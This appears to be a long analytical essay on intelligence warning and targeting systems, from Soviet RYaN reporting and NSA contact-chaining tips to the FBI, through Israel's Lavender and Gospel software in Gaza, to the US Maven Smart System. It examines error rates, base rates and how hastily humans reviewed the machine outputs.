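NORAD had the easier task because radar can detect a missile in flight, while no instrument can measure intention. Even with honest reporting, the KGB would have struggled to judge intentions through RYaN. It could still have adopted some of the American practices. It could have asked stations for evidence against an attack, recorded how often each indicator appeared in ordinary months, and given weight to a source such as Rupp, whose reporting did not depend on the list of indicators. The Centre instead required a steady volume of reports and interpreted them all on the assumption that an attack was approaching.

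American officers had dealt with about seven display conferences a day, none of which turned out to involve an attack. They expected a strange reading to be false, and they could check it against sensors that did not share a computer with the display. They needed both, because the expectation alone might have led them to dismiss a real attack, and the sensors would have been little use if the officers had not thought to check them.

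A Soviet officer also doubted a warning of attack on the night of 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer. An early-warning satellite had signalled the launch of one missile from the United States and then four more, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre near Moscow, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had only recently entered service. The satellite had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. Soviet ground radars, which could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, found nothing when the missiles should have come into range, but Petrov had to make his report several minutes earlier.

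## Automated phone tips to the FBI after September 2001

NORAD's officers in 1980 saw every alarm as it came in, but in 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States, intercepted more messages than its linguists could promptly read. After the attacks of 11 September, the agency used computers to search telephone records for people in contact with suspected terrorists and sent the results to the FBI as tips. The search was fast and cheap, but FBI agents had to investigate the tips one at a time.

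### Two messages from 10 September

The day before the attacks, the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic between suspected members of al-Qaeda, but nobody translated them until 12 September. CNN (2002) gave the wording as "the match begins tomorrow" and "Tomorrow is zero day". *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002) gave it as "the match is about to begin" and "tomorrow is zero hour", and reported that the NSA considered the messages "high priority" but not "top priority".

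Translating the two intercepted messages sooner might not have helped much, although they became the standard example of a warning lost in a backlog. A senior official quoted by Police1 pointed out that the messages gave no place, no target and no sign of how reliable they were. The congressional Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) similarly found that nothing the agencies had collected identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks, though some of it was clearly relevant, particularly when read together. According to The News' *WTC attacks*, the NSA had already reported at least 33 intercepts between May and July that suggested an attack might be imminent. Prompt translation would have added two more, which gave a date but no target.

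The government had better leads than these tips before the attacks. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, officials had information about key members of the plot, and the 9/11 Commission thought that pursuing it might have derailed the plot. If so, too little follow-up was at least as much of a problem as too few leads.

### From a suspect's number to a tip

President Bush authorised the programme code-named STELLARWIND on 4 October 2001. It let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without a court order and collect metadata in bulk, meaning records of which numbers and addresses had been in contact but not what was said. Congress later ordered a joint review from the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), the internal watchdogs of the Justice and Defense departments and three intelligence bodies. According to the Lincoln Daily News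 (2009), the public version disclosed that most of the programme's leads had nothing to do with terrorism. The figures behind that statement came out in April 2015, when the Justice Department gave the New York Times a censored copy of the full report.

The search began with a phone number that an analyst had reason to connect with terrorism, such as the mobile number of a courier in Pakistan. A shift coordinator normally had to agree that the suspicion was reasonable. Software then listed every number that had been in contact with the courier's phone, then every number in contact with those, and sometimes went one step further. The NSA called this contact chaining and called each step a hop. If each phone had 40 contacts and no two phones shared any, the first hop would add 40 numbers, the second 1,600 and the third 64,000. NSA analysts eventually decided that going beyond two hops was not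 useful.

Some searches ran without an analyst starting them. Every day, software compared newly arrived records with an "alert list" of suspect numbers and passed any contact with an American number to an analyst, who decided whether to report it. In August 2006 the NSA estimated that its analysts would see only about one in four million of the call records it held.

In the early months, much less of this huge triage took place between the NSA and the FBI. *A Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the NSA at first reported most contacts between an American number and a suspect one, as well as American numbers two and three hops away.

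A dotted line divided each report. The source and method appeared above it, for the few FBI staff with clearance for the programme. Field agents, who had to check the tips, received only the part below the line. They were told that the information came from "an established and reliable source" and that they could not use it in affidavits, subpoenas or court.

### Agents and their complaints

Two FBI analysts handled the tips at first. One left in February 2002, and the other managed them alone for about a year. She looked up each number in the bureau's files and in public databases, then wrote a message assigning it to a field office. For part of that time she collected the NSA's reports at FBI headquarters, drove to the NSA to write the messages, and drove back to have them approved. She suspected that managers had arranged this "for show". She called her hours "ridiculous", but told the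 inspector general that she had felt no pressure to add staff because the process was working well.

Most early tips went to FBI field offices as "action" leads, which the offices had to investigate, usually at once, because the FBI expected a second attack. Censors blacked out the total number of tips in the released report. A New York Times article from January 2006, excerpted by the digital rights group EFF, described thousands of tips a month and hundreds of agents checking them. Officials told the newspaper that virtually all the tips led to dead ends or innocent Americans.

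Agents complained most that the tips gave them too little information. They often did not know how many calls two phones had exchanged, how long the calls lasted, or who else used the foreign phone. The last of these mattered in Seattle, where agents interviewed several people whose numbers had been in contact with a suspect phone abroad. They learned that relatives abroad who had no telephone at home had called these people through a prepaid service at a local shop. The NSA may have been right that a terrorist used the shop's number, but other people in the neighbourhood used it too.

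The secrecy also led some agents to mistake new information for their own. When they recognised a tipped number from one of their cases, they accused headquarters of sending their own information back to them. One of the two analysts said headquarters seldom did this. The tip usually reflected a new foreign contact for a number the agent already knew, but the analyst could not reveal where it came from. The agents' mistake was the opposite of the one in the missile truck example, where three sources looked independent but were not.

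One supervisor said that headquarters had turned the field offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for every lead, however thin. The tips gave him too little information to rank them against his other work. Another said that the programme's special status kept him from ranking the tips as he thought right, and that very few would have been priorities without it. According to an FBI unit chief, the offices could say little beyond "You're sending us garbage" when the NSA asked what had come of its leads.

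The FBI changed its handling of the tips in several steps. The analysts added the NSA's rating of each tip and began to hold back weak ones. In February 2003 a small FBI team moved into the NSA full time. It read draft reports, added what the bureau already knew, and set its own priorities, generally reserving action leads for numbers new to the FBI. In July 2003 headquarters took over issuing national security letters, which let the bureau demand a subscriber's name from a telephone company without a court order. Agents had doubted that a tip alone gave them grounds to open the investigation that such a letter required. Headquarters avoided this problem by issuing the letters from an administrative file, which broke FBI policy. It did not open an investigative file until November 2006.

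From October 2003, agents could also conduct a "threat assessment", a lighter inquiry that needed no formal investigation. They searched databases, sometimes interviewed the subscriber, and usually closed the lead. A year later, headquarters required offices to report the results. Until then, the FBI had sent out tips for three years without a systematic way to learn which kinds were worth sending. Even after the changes, action leads made up about half of those sent to Detroit and Seattle, the two offices the inspector general visited. Nationwide, only 5% of the metadata leads had received what was apparently the NSA's top rating.

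### How many tips mattered

In January 2006, with Congress asking questions, the FBI tried to measure what the tips had produced. About 30 analysts spent a week tracing a random sample of the telephone numbers and email addresses received from 2001 through 2005. They called a tip "significant" if it led to any of these results:

- the identification of a terrorist
- the deportation of a suspected terrorist from the United States
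- the recruitment of an informant who could report on terrorists

By this definition, 1.2% of the tips were significant.

The definition was strict, so a tip that merely caused an office to open an investigation did not count. The analysts had started with a broader test but dropped it, partly because they had only a week. Their files were also incomplete. Headquarters had filtered out 28% of the sampled tips without sending them to anyone, and field offices had recorded no results for another 22%. The study counted all of these tips as not significant. Excluding them would roughly double the yield, to 2.4% of the tips with a known outcome. The analysts could have telephoned the offices to fill the gaps, but the FBI feared that asking would expose the programme.

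A second review covered every email address the NSA derived from metadata and sent to the FBI between August 2004 and January 2006. None was significant, though many of the investigations were still open. Email addresses made up only about 12% of the first sample, so this result is weak evidence about telephone numbers, which were most of what the NSA sent. Press accounts have confused these details. Techdirt's *NSA's Stellar Wind Program Was Almost Completely Useless, Hidden From FISA Court* ends the first sample in 2004 and applies the second review to the programme's warrantless wiretapping, which was a separate activity.

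FBI executives told Congress that the programme was "of value", and the bureau's lawyers said that the 1.2% figure was part of the reason. The inspector general thought the information had helped in some cases but played a "limited role" overall. None of the field agents he interviewed could name an investigation in their office in which a tip had been important.

### One plotter in ten thousand numbers

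So few telephone users are plotters that the NSA's tips could have a low yield even if its analysts and software were good.

Suppose that one of 10,000 telephone numbers belongs to somebody plotting an attack. A test flags a plotter's number 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of innocent numbers. On average it will flag 0.99 guilty numbers and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, innocent ones. The share of flags that are right is

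0.99 / (0.99 + 99.99) = 0.98%.

The test has done a great deal, since it has raised the chance that a given number is the plotter's from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. An agent who receives the flags will still find an innocent subscriber 99 times out of 100, and may well conclude that the test is useless. (The resemblance to the FBI's 1.2% is a coincidence, because these figures are invented.)

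Even if the test caught every plotter, about 99% of its flags would still be wrong. Flagging fewer innocent people would help far more. If the test wrongly flagged one in 1,000 innocent people, about 9% of its flags would be right, and at one in 10,000, about half would be.

Contact chaining also improves the odds by starting from a suspect. A number that has been in touch with a courier's phone is more likely to matter than one picked from the directory, but this advantage shrinks quickly with distance. If the courier has one accomplice, who is among his 40 direct contacts, each number has a one in 40 chance of being the accomplice's. If the accomplice is instead among the 1,600 numbers at the second hop, the chance is one in 1,600. The inspector general was not surprised by the poor results, because most tips concerned numbers that were at best one or two steps from a suspect's.

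If a second test were as accurate as the first and did not share its mistakes, it would narrow the 101 flagged numbers to about two, one of them the plotter's. Another program searching the same call records would still flag the people who received calls from the shop. Interviews could clear them, but took agents' time.

### The case for following every lead

Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, told the inspector general that a low share of useful tips was no reason to dismiss a programme. His rule after the attacks was that "no lead goes unaddressed", and he compared the agents' frustration with the tips to their frustration with the thousands of calls from the public.

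Rough arithmetic supports him. At a yield of 1.2%, the FBI needed about 83 tips for each significant one. Headquarters filtered out 23 of these, which left 60 for the field. If each took an agent a day, a significant result required twelve weeks of one person's work. Many people would think that worthwhile to identify a terrorist. But nobody recorded how long the tips took, or what the agents would otherwise have been doing. The supervisors objected that they could not weigh the tips properly against their other leads. Investigating the other tips also intruded on the people they concerned. The FBI could learn where these people worked, where they had travelled and who their relatives were, and it generally kept what it found in its databases even after clearing them.

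Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time, thought the FBI had misunderstood the tips, treating them as "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads" for building a picture. He also argued that the programme had helped show that terrorists were less embedded in the United States than officials had feared.

The example above also shows the value of ruling people out. The test lowers the chance that any particular unflagged number belongs to the plotter from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. By checking the 101 flagged numbers, the FBI could stop worrying about nearly all of the other 9,899. But this depends on the test catching 99% of plotters, and nobody knew what share STELLARWIND caught. A plotter who bought a new phone and never contacted a known suspect would not appear in any chain. In its studies, the FBI counted the useful tips but could not count the people the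 chains had missed. Hayden's conclusion about the size of the threat may have been right, but the absence of useful tips was weak evidence for it.

Hayden told the Senate in 2006 that, had the programme existed before September 2001, it would almost certainly have identified and located two of the hijackers, Khalid Almihdhar and Nawaf Alhazmi. Nobody can test that claim. The inspector general could examine five cases that officials often cited as successes, though censors removed the names and most of the details before publication. They were a mixed group:

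- The FBI had failed to learn that a man it was interested in had returned to the country, and a tip helped agents find him and put him under surveillance. A bureau analyst thought that the FBI would probably have worked it out eventually.
- A tip led to a national security investigation that came before a criminal case and a conviction. The FBI said that the information had no value, or no use, in the criminal case itself.
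- The NSA recommended that the FBI present another case as a success, but the bureau's counterterrorism division said that the programme's reporting had not factored in the investigation. The inspector general thought it might have played some indirect part.

In a 2007 briefing paper, the FBI argued that such tracing is a poor measure of value because investigators combine many sources and may also deter plots before they form. Both reasons are plausible. Since investigators combine sources, it is unfair to demand that a single tip solve a case. But the deterrence argument would justify almost any programme, because an agency can always claim to have prevented attacks that nobody was planning.

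The CIA also received reports from the programme and could not settle the question either. It kept no systematic record of how its officers used the reports. Its inspector general found that too few working analysts had clearance for the programme, and that those who did had too much else to read. Some told him that much of the reporting was vague or lacked context, so they relied on other sources.

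### Bulk call records under the court

The NSA continued to collect call records after STELLARWIND ended. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret to approve intelligence surveillance, authorised the collection under a law on business records. The court required the NSA to have a reasonable suspicion about a number before using it to search the database.

In January 2009 the Justice Department informed the court that the daily alert list had not followed this rule. The NSA had told the judges that every number on the list had met the standard, but nobody had checked most of them against it. Analysts had to justify the searches they ran by hand, but the automatic search ran each day on numbers that nobody had checked. On 2 March the court wrote that it had lost confidence in the government's efforts to comply. It barred the NSA from searching the records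 without permission for each number, except to meet an imminent threat to life. It let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly described the records as vital to national security.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the bulk telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The board accepted that the records sometimes helped show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which saved investigators from chasing false leads. It doubted that this justified collecting the whole country's records, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

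## Machine-generated targets in Gaza

In Gaza, the Israeli army used software to propose buildings and people for air strikes. A false alarm there could kill a family, whereas a bad tip from the NSA wasted some of an FBI agent's time and put an innocent person through an interview. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Israel responded with bombing so heavy that its list of known targets soon ran low. Some intelligence officers later told journalists that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person the software marked. The army denies that it worked this way.

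### A directorate for finding targets

Israel's air force had run out of targets before. In *'A mass assassination factory'*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, intelligence sources recalled that at 100 to 200 attacks a day, nothing of military value was left after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. The army was slow to fill its target bank, a list of exact locations kept ready for a war. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it, according to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald.

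JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’* reports that the army's Intelligence Directorate founded a centre in March 2019 to produce targets faster. The Jerusalem Post visited it in 2023 and found 200 soldiers working in one place, most of them in their mid-twenties and trained in a three-month targeting course. Before 2019, people doing this work were scattered across units that sometimes kept information from one another. An air force officer might write down a target during a telephone call and then type it into another system. The newspaper reported that AI had cut the time to "incriminate" a new target from 24 hours to three minutes. Putting everyone in the same building must have helped too, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

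Those figures also differ widely. The most famous comes from Aviv Kochavi, the army's chief of staff until January 2023, in Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*.

| Who gave the figure | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, late 2022 (JNS) | A year's targets | The same number in a month or two | 6 to 12 times |
| The Jerusalem Post, 2023 | 10 targets in 10 days | About 100 in 10 days | 10 times |
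| Kochavi, 2023 (Ynetnews) | 50 a year in Gaza | 100 a day in the war of May 2021 | 730 times |

The last row compares quiet years with days of war, when fighters move around and give away their positions by firing rockets. Analysts would have found more targets in such a week even without software. The "machine" in Kochavi's account was the whole directorate, including its hundreds of officers and soldiers. He added that the army attacked only half of the 100 targets. The other two rows suggest that the reorganisation raised routine output about tenfold.

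Attacks rose less steeply than that. By 10 November 2023 the army had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021 and at most 122 a day in 2014. On 2 November the army announced that software called the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. That help could have been anything from finding an unknown tunnel to updating an old file.

### The Gospel and Lavender

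The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes the locations of tunnels, launchers and other suspected military sites as targets. It draws on data that soldiers call "the pool", which includes intercepted messages, satellite and drone pictures, and social networks. Hundreds of separate algorithms search this material and pass their estimates to the Gospel. One looked through thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer told the Washington Post that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst vets the suggestion, and a senior officer enters it in the target bank.

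*Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions that the army's stated goal is a "complete match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. That would be a strong check if the analyst worked from the sources without knowing the software's answer, but an analyst who starts from the answer and looks for support could agree with it for much weaker reasons.

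Lavender is software that identifies people as potential targets. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), a second +972 investigation, describes it based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war. They said that engineers gave the software data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned what these members had in common, then scored almost everyone else in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how closely they resembled the known members. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise a person's score. Officers chose the score above which a person became a potential target.

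Four of the officers said that Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak. The number depended on the cutoff score and on how "Hamas operative" was defined, which at times included police officers and civil defence workers. One source who had worked with the engineers said that the training data also included civil defence workers. If so, the software had learned to treat some civilian patterns of telephone use as signs of a militant.

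Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted an officer when a man marked as a target entered his family home. The officers said the army preferred to strike targets at home because they were easier to find there. They also said that during the first weeks, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

Software also helped to count civilians. One soldier told the Washington Post how his unit assessed about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts used the number of phones connecting to a nearby mast to estimate how many people remained in a district, then divided by the usual population. If the result was 25% or less, a green light meant they should pass the building to a commander. For example, if 10,000 people normally live in the district and the phone data suggest that 2,000 remain, the result is 20%, which is green. But if half the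 remaining people had dead batteries, the true figure would be 40%, and small children have no phones. A district average also doesn't show whether a particular family has left. The soldier thought that telephoning residents, as the army might once have done, would have been slower but more accurate.

### Ninety per cent and twenty seconds

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked. The staff judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

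If the 90% accuracy figure held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 of them did not belong there. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of roughly three and a half points, so the number wrongly listed could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The system is still a far better detector than the NSA's call chains. It would wrongly mark only about one in 600 of Gaza's other residents, and militants are much more common in Gaza than plotters are in the United States.

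But the 90% applies only to the cutoff score that officers were using when they took the sample. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, among whom mistakes should be more common. The number of people on the list also looks high. +972 Magazine reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, they would make up only 81% of the list. Members of Islamic Jihad and the looser definitions of an operative could each account for part of the gap.

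B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He confirmed only that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks, and he could do that by listening to the target's voice. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting a target from either system took between three minutes and five hours, and that the target centre had a staff of about 300. The table shows how long various checks of all 37,000 people would have taken if the entire staff had done nothing else for 12 hours a day.

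| Time for each person | Total reviewer-hours | Time for a staff of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 6 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 10 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 51 days |

However, the army could have checked only the people it was about to attack, rather than everyone at once. At 430 targets of all kinds a day, reviewing each for an hour would have taken 36 people working 12-hour shifts, and reviewing each for five hours would have taken 179. Many of the 300 were not qualified analysts, and they had other work, such as finding targets and confirming that they had not moved. Even so, a shortage of reviewers does not seem enough to explain a 20-second check. One of Abraham's sources instead defended short reviews by saying that a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and that in war one accepts the software's margin of error. B. recalled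 superiors shouting for more targets.

A longer check would also have needed different evidence. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or another man. The phone's history would raise the new owner's score, and the tracking software might then use the same phone to detect when he was at home. An officer who listened to a call would hear a man's voice and approve. All three steps would rely on the same false assumption about who owned the phone, so their errors would be correlated. A recent photograph or an informant who knew the family could have exposed the mistake. The Washington Post reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war, and that some soldiers attacked with none.

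Better identification would not have prevented most of the civilian deaths that these rules allowed. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. In 100 strikes on such houses, with 10% of the targets misidentified, the bombs would kill ten misidentified men and 1,000 other civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 of these 1,010 people, or about 11%. The other 900 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants.

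### The army's reply

The army rejects this account. In its *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. A fuller statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), which the army updated in October 2026, sets out four steps:

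- Software directs an analyst to material that may be relevant.
- The analyst examines the sources independently and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target.
- An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
- An operational commander decides whether to strike, after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that particular attack.

Under these rules, nobody may rely on Lavender or the Gospel alone. The army says the tools make analysis more precise and reduce mistakes, which is plausible because software can combine files that separate offices would have kept apart. B. himself defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

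Much of the disagreement is about whether practice followed the rules. A standing order that requires independent review is not evidence of how long anyone spent on it in October 2023. The statement does not give an error rate, an average review time or the number of people in the database. The claim that the army has no predictive system is harder to reconcile with other evidence. Abraham obtained a recording of a lecture given at Tel Aviv University in 2023, before the war, in which the head of an army data science centre described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

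### What later reporting added

The Washington Post conducted its own interviews with more than a dozen people. It also described Lavender's scores and reported that, at certain times, the only check was whether the target was male. Some of its anonymous sources may also have spoken to Abraham, so the two accounts might not be fully independent. The Post also found that reviewers did not all work at the same speed. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports knew either.

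Abraham's sources disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, while others said the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in and the list grew later still. This makes it hard to say how many people the army killed because of a Lavender score, and no reliable count exists. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judged in 2024 that the evidence pointed more to gains in speed than in accuracy, but that outsiders could not fully test the claims without access to the systems.

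In February 2025, an Associated Press article carried by Fortune (2025) cited internal company data showing that the army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. The army adopted commercial AI quickly, but this figure doesn't measure how many targets the AI produced. Legal criticism has also grown. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Kurz, 2026), published by the German site netzpolitik.org, reports an analysis that found that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law.

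In the newest +972 investigation, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel puts more of the responsibility on political leaders and argues that the software made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. According to a summary in Anadolu's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını* (2026), the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet after 48 hours that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to bomb whatever he had. If this is accurate, the demand for more targets came first, and the software let the army meet it with a file for every strike.

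### The missed warning of 7 October

The army had also been investing in this technology in the years before Hamas's surprise attack. Yossi Sariel took command of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, in 2021. In a book, he had called people a "bottleneck" in producing targets and predicted that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language analysts within five years. A source told the Washington Post that by October 2023, 60% of the unit worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier. The unit had cut Arabic specialists, although an internal audit found that some of its language software misunderstood important slang.

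Two former senior commanders told the newspaper that this emphasis was a significant reason for the surprise. Junior analysts could once take a warning straight to top commanders, but by 2023 this had become harder. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans to break through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. These critics may have resented Sariel, since he had removed several officers who resisted AI.

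Roni Numa, a reserve general, leads an official team examining how the defence establishment handled "Jericho Wall", its name for a Hamas attack plan it had obtained before the war. In July 2026, before the team had finished, he similarly criticised the reliance on technical means in place of a professional understanding of language and culture, according to Arutz Sheva's *כך נולד הכשל המודיעיני* (2026).

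The army's own inquiries, summarised in February 2025, mostly blamed a belief that Hamas wanted quiet and could not mount a large attack. Kochavi had expressed the same confidence in late 2022, in the speech where he praised the new target centre, saying that Hamas was "not even thinking of responding" to Israeli strikes. The centre's success did not support this belief, because its lists of tunnels and launchers did not show what Hamas intended.

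This explanation fits the known facts better than a simple failure of technology, because Israel had the plan and an analyst had understood it. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, compares the failure with the surprise of October 1973, when Israeli intelligence also had good evidence and discounted it. He blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy, and too much confidence in technology. Since the first two were enough to cause a disaster in 1973, AI cannot have been necessary for another in 2023. But it may have made one more likely by reducing the number of people who knew Arabic well and could make a commander listen.

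An independent inquiry could ask those commanders what they read and whom they refused to see, but three years after the attack Israel had not appointed a state commission. The Jerusalem Post's *Former Shin Bet deputy chief calls for October 7 inquiry* reports that Netanyahu and Ronen Bar, who headed the Shin Bet security service at the time of the attack, have given conflicting accounts. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, critics of the government told Helm (2026) that Israel is likely to lose more evidence the longer it waits.

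## The Maven Smart System and the war with Iran

The US armed forces also use software to find targets. Their Maven Smart System puts drone video, satellite pictures and other intelligence on a single map, marks possible targets, and ranks the aircraft and weapons that could hit them. In exercises, about 20 soldiers using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 war in Iraq. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the system helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That morning, missiles also hit a primary school in the town of Minab. An American database still listed the school as a military building.

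### More video than anyone could watch

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it went unseen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* offers a comparison from Maxar, a company that sells satellite images, but gives no figure for the military backlog. Maxar's chief technology officer said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's satellites alone would take about 31,000 analysts.

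In 2017 Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven, a team to bring AI into military operations, and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, in charge. Its early software used computer vision, which recognises objects in pictures, to find vehicles and people in drone footage. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a company that specialises in combining data from different sources, then became the main industry partner.

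Cukor wanted more than a program for analysing video. He later recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a Georgetown University study (Probasco, 2024), reports that he also wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, so that finding a target and firing at it became parts of one process.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) dates the software's first battlefield use, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, to December 2017. American forces also used it in October 2019 during their raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a man named Barakat, lost his right arm. Maven had correctly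 detected a vehicle, but people made the separate judgement that it was hostile, and they made it in the middle of a raid.

The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. Shabibi argues that civilian harm rose after Maven arrived and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. But the number of strikes Maven assisted is still classified, so it is also hard to show that the software caused the increase.

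### From a picture to a strike

Suppose a drone films a truck that might carry a rocket launcher. A computer-vision model finds the truck, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst can check radar or intercepted signals from the same spot without leaving the map, then confirm or correct the model's label. Once someone selects the truck as a target, the software ranks the aircraft and weapons in the area by distance, fuel and time to strike. An authorized user picks an option, orders the attack through the same program, and watches the result on video.

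Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Analysts sometimes had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Joining the systems saves time and leaves fewer chances for copying errors. But the ranked list only covers how to hit the truck, and doesn't show whether the truck is carrying something harmless, such as water pipes.

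Palantir later added tools based on large language models. With Maven Threads, analysts can ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that draw on an organisation's own information, and Maven Logic lets people who can't program build new functions. Another feature helps staff work through the rules on sharing intelligence with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said language models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret what an enemy intends.

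In Batir's example, the software moves from processing into analysis. When a detection model draws a yellow box around a truck, an analyst can check it by looking at the picture. But no single picture can confirm a language model's report that a brigade is preparing to fire, so the analyst has to weigh the evidence, which takes much longer.

An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together these gains would make targeting 50 times faster, but the article gives no measurements to support either one. The article also argues that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour. The design makes that possible, but the article's evidence is about speed and staffing, not rigour.

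At the start of the war with Iran, the language tools all ran on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, so the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the Pentagon would never again depend on a single model. He was worried about supply, but having several models would also make it easier to check one against another.

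### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps, which the US Army keeps ready to send to crises at short notice, helped develop the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco and a research team attended one exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. Their study reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 war in Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Time-critical targets may soon move or disappear. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

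The exercises covered the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out unlawful or invalid ones, setting priorities, assigning each target to a unit, and firing. They started with basic simulations and ended with firing live rounds at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the work, judged progress by how efficient the targeting was.

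The comparison therefore covers output and staff numbers, but gives no error rate, definition of "performance" or estimate of harm to civilians. A practice range has no school next to the target and no enemy disguising its launchers. The 2003 cell also had to work day and night through a real campaign. If the 2,000 includes everyone on its roster and the 20 includes only the people on one shift, part of the difference comes from how staff were counted.

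Cukor's percentages are another reason to doubt that software did the work of 1,980 people. If 2,000 people spent 3% of their time on analysis, they did as much as 60 people analysing full-time. A program that removed every other task would still leave work for those 60, three times as many people as the corps had in its cell. The rest of the reduction in staff must have come from faster analysis, less analysis, or work that people outside the cell had taken over. This estimate is rough because Cukor was describing the old way of working in general.

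The comparison does not list the 2,000 jobs, but descriptions of the old process suggest that the work that disappeared was mostly clerical, such as gathering data from separate terminals, retyping coordinates and passing requests up the chain of command. Software also took over much of the counting of vehicles and people in pictures.

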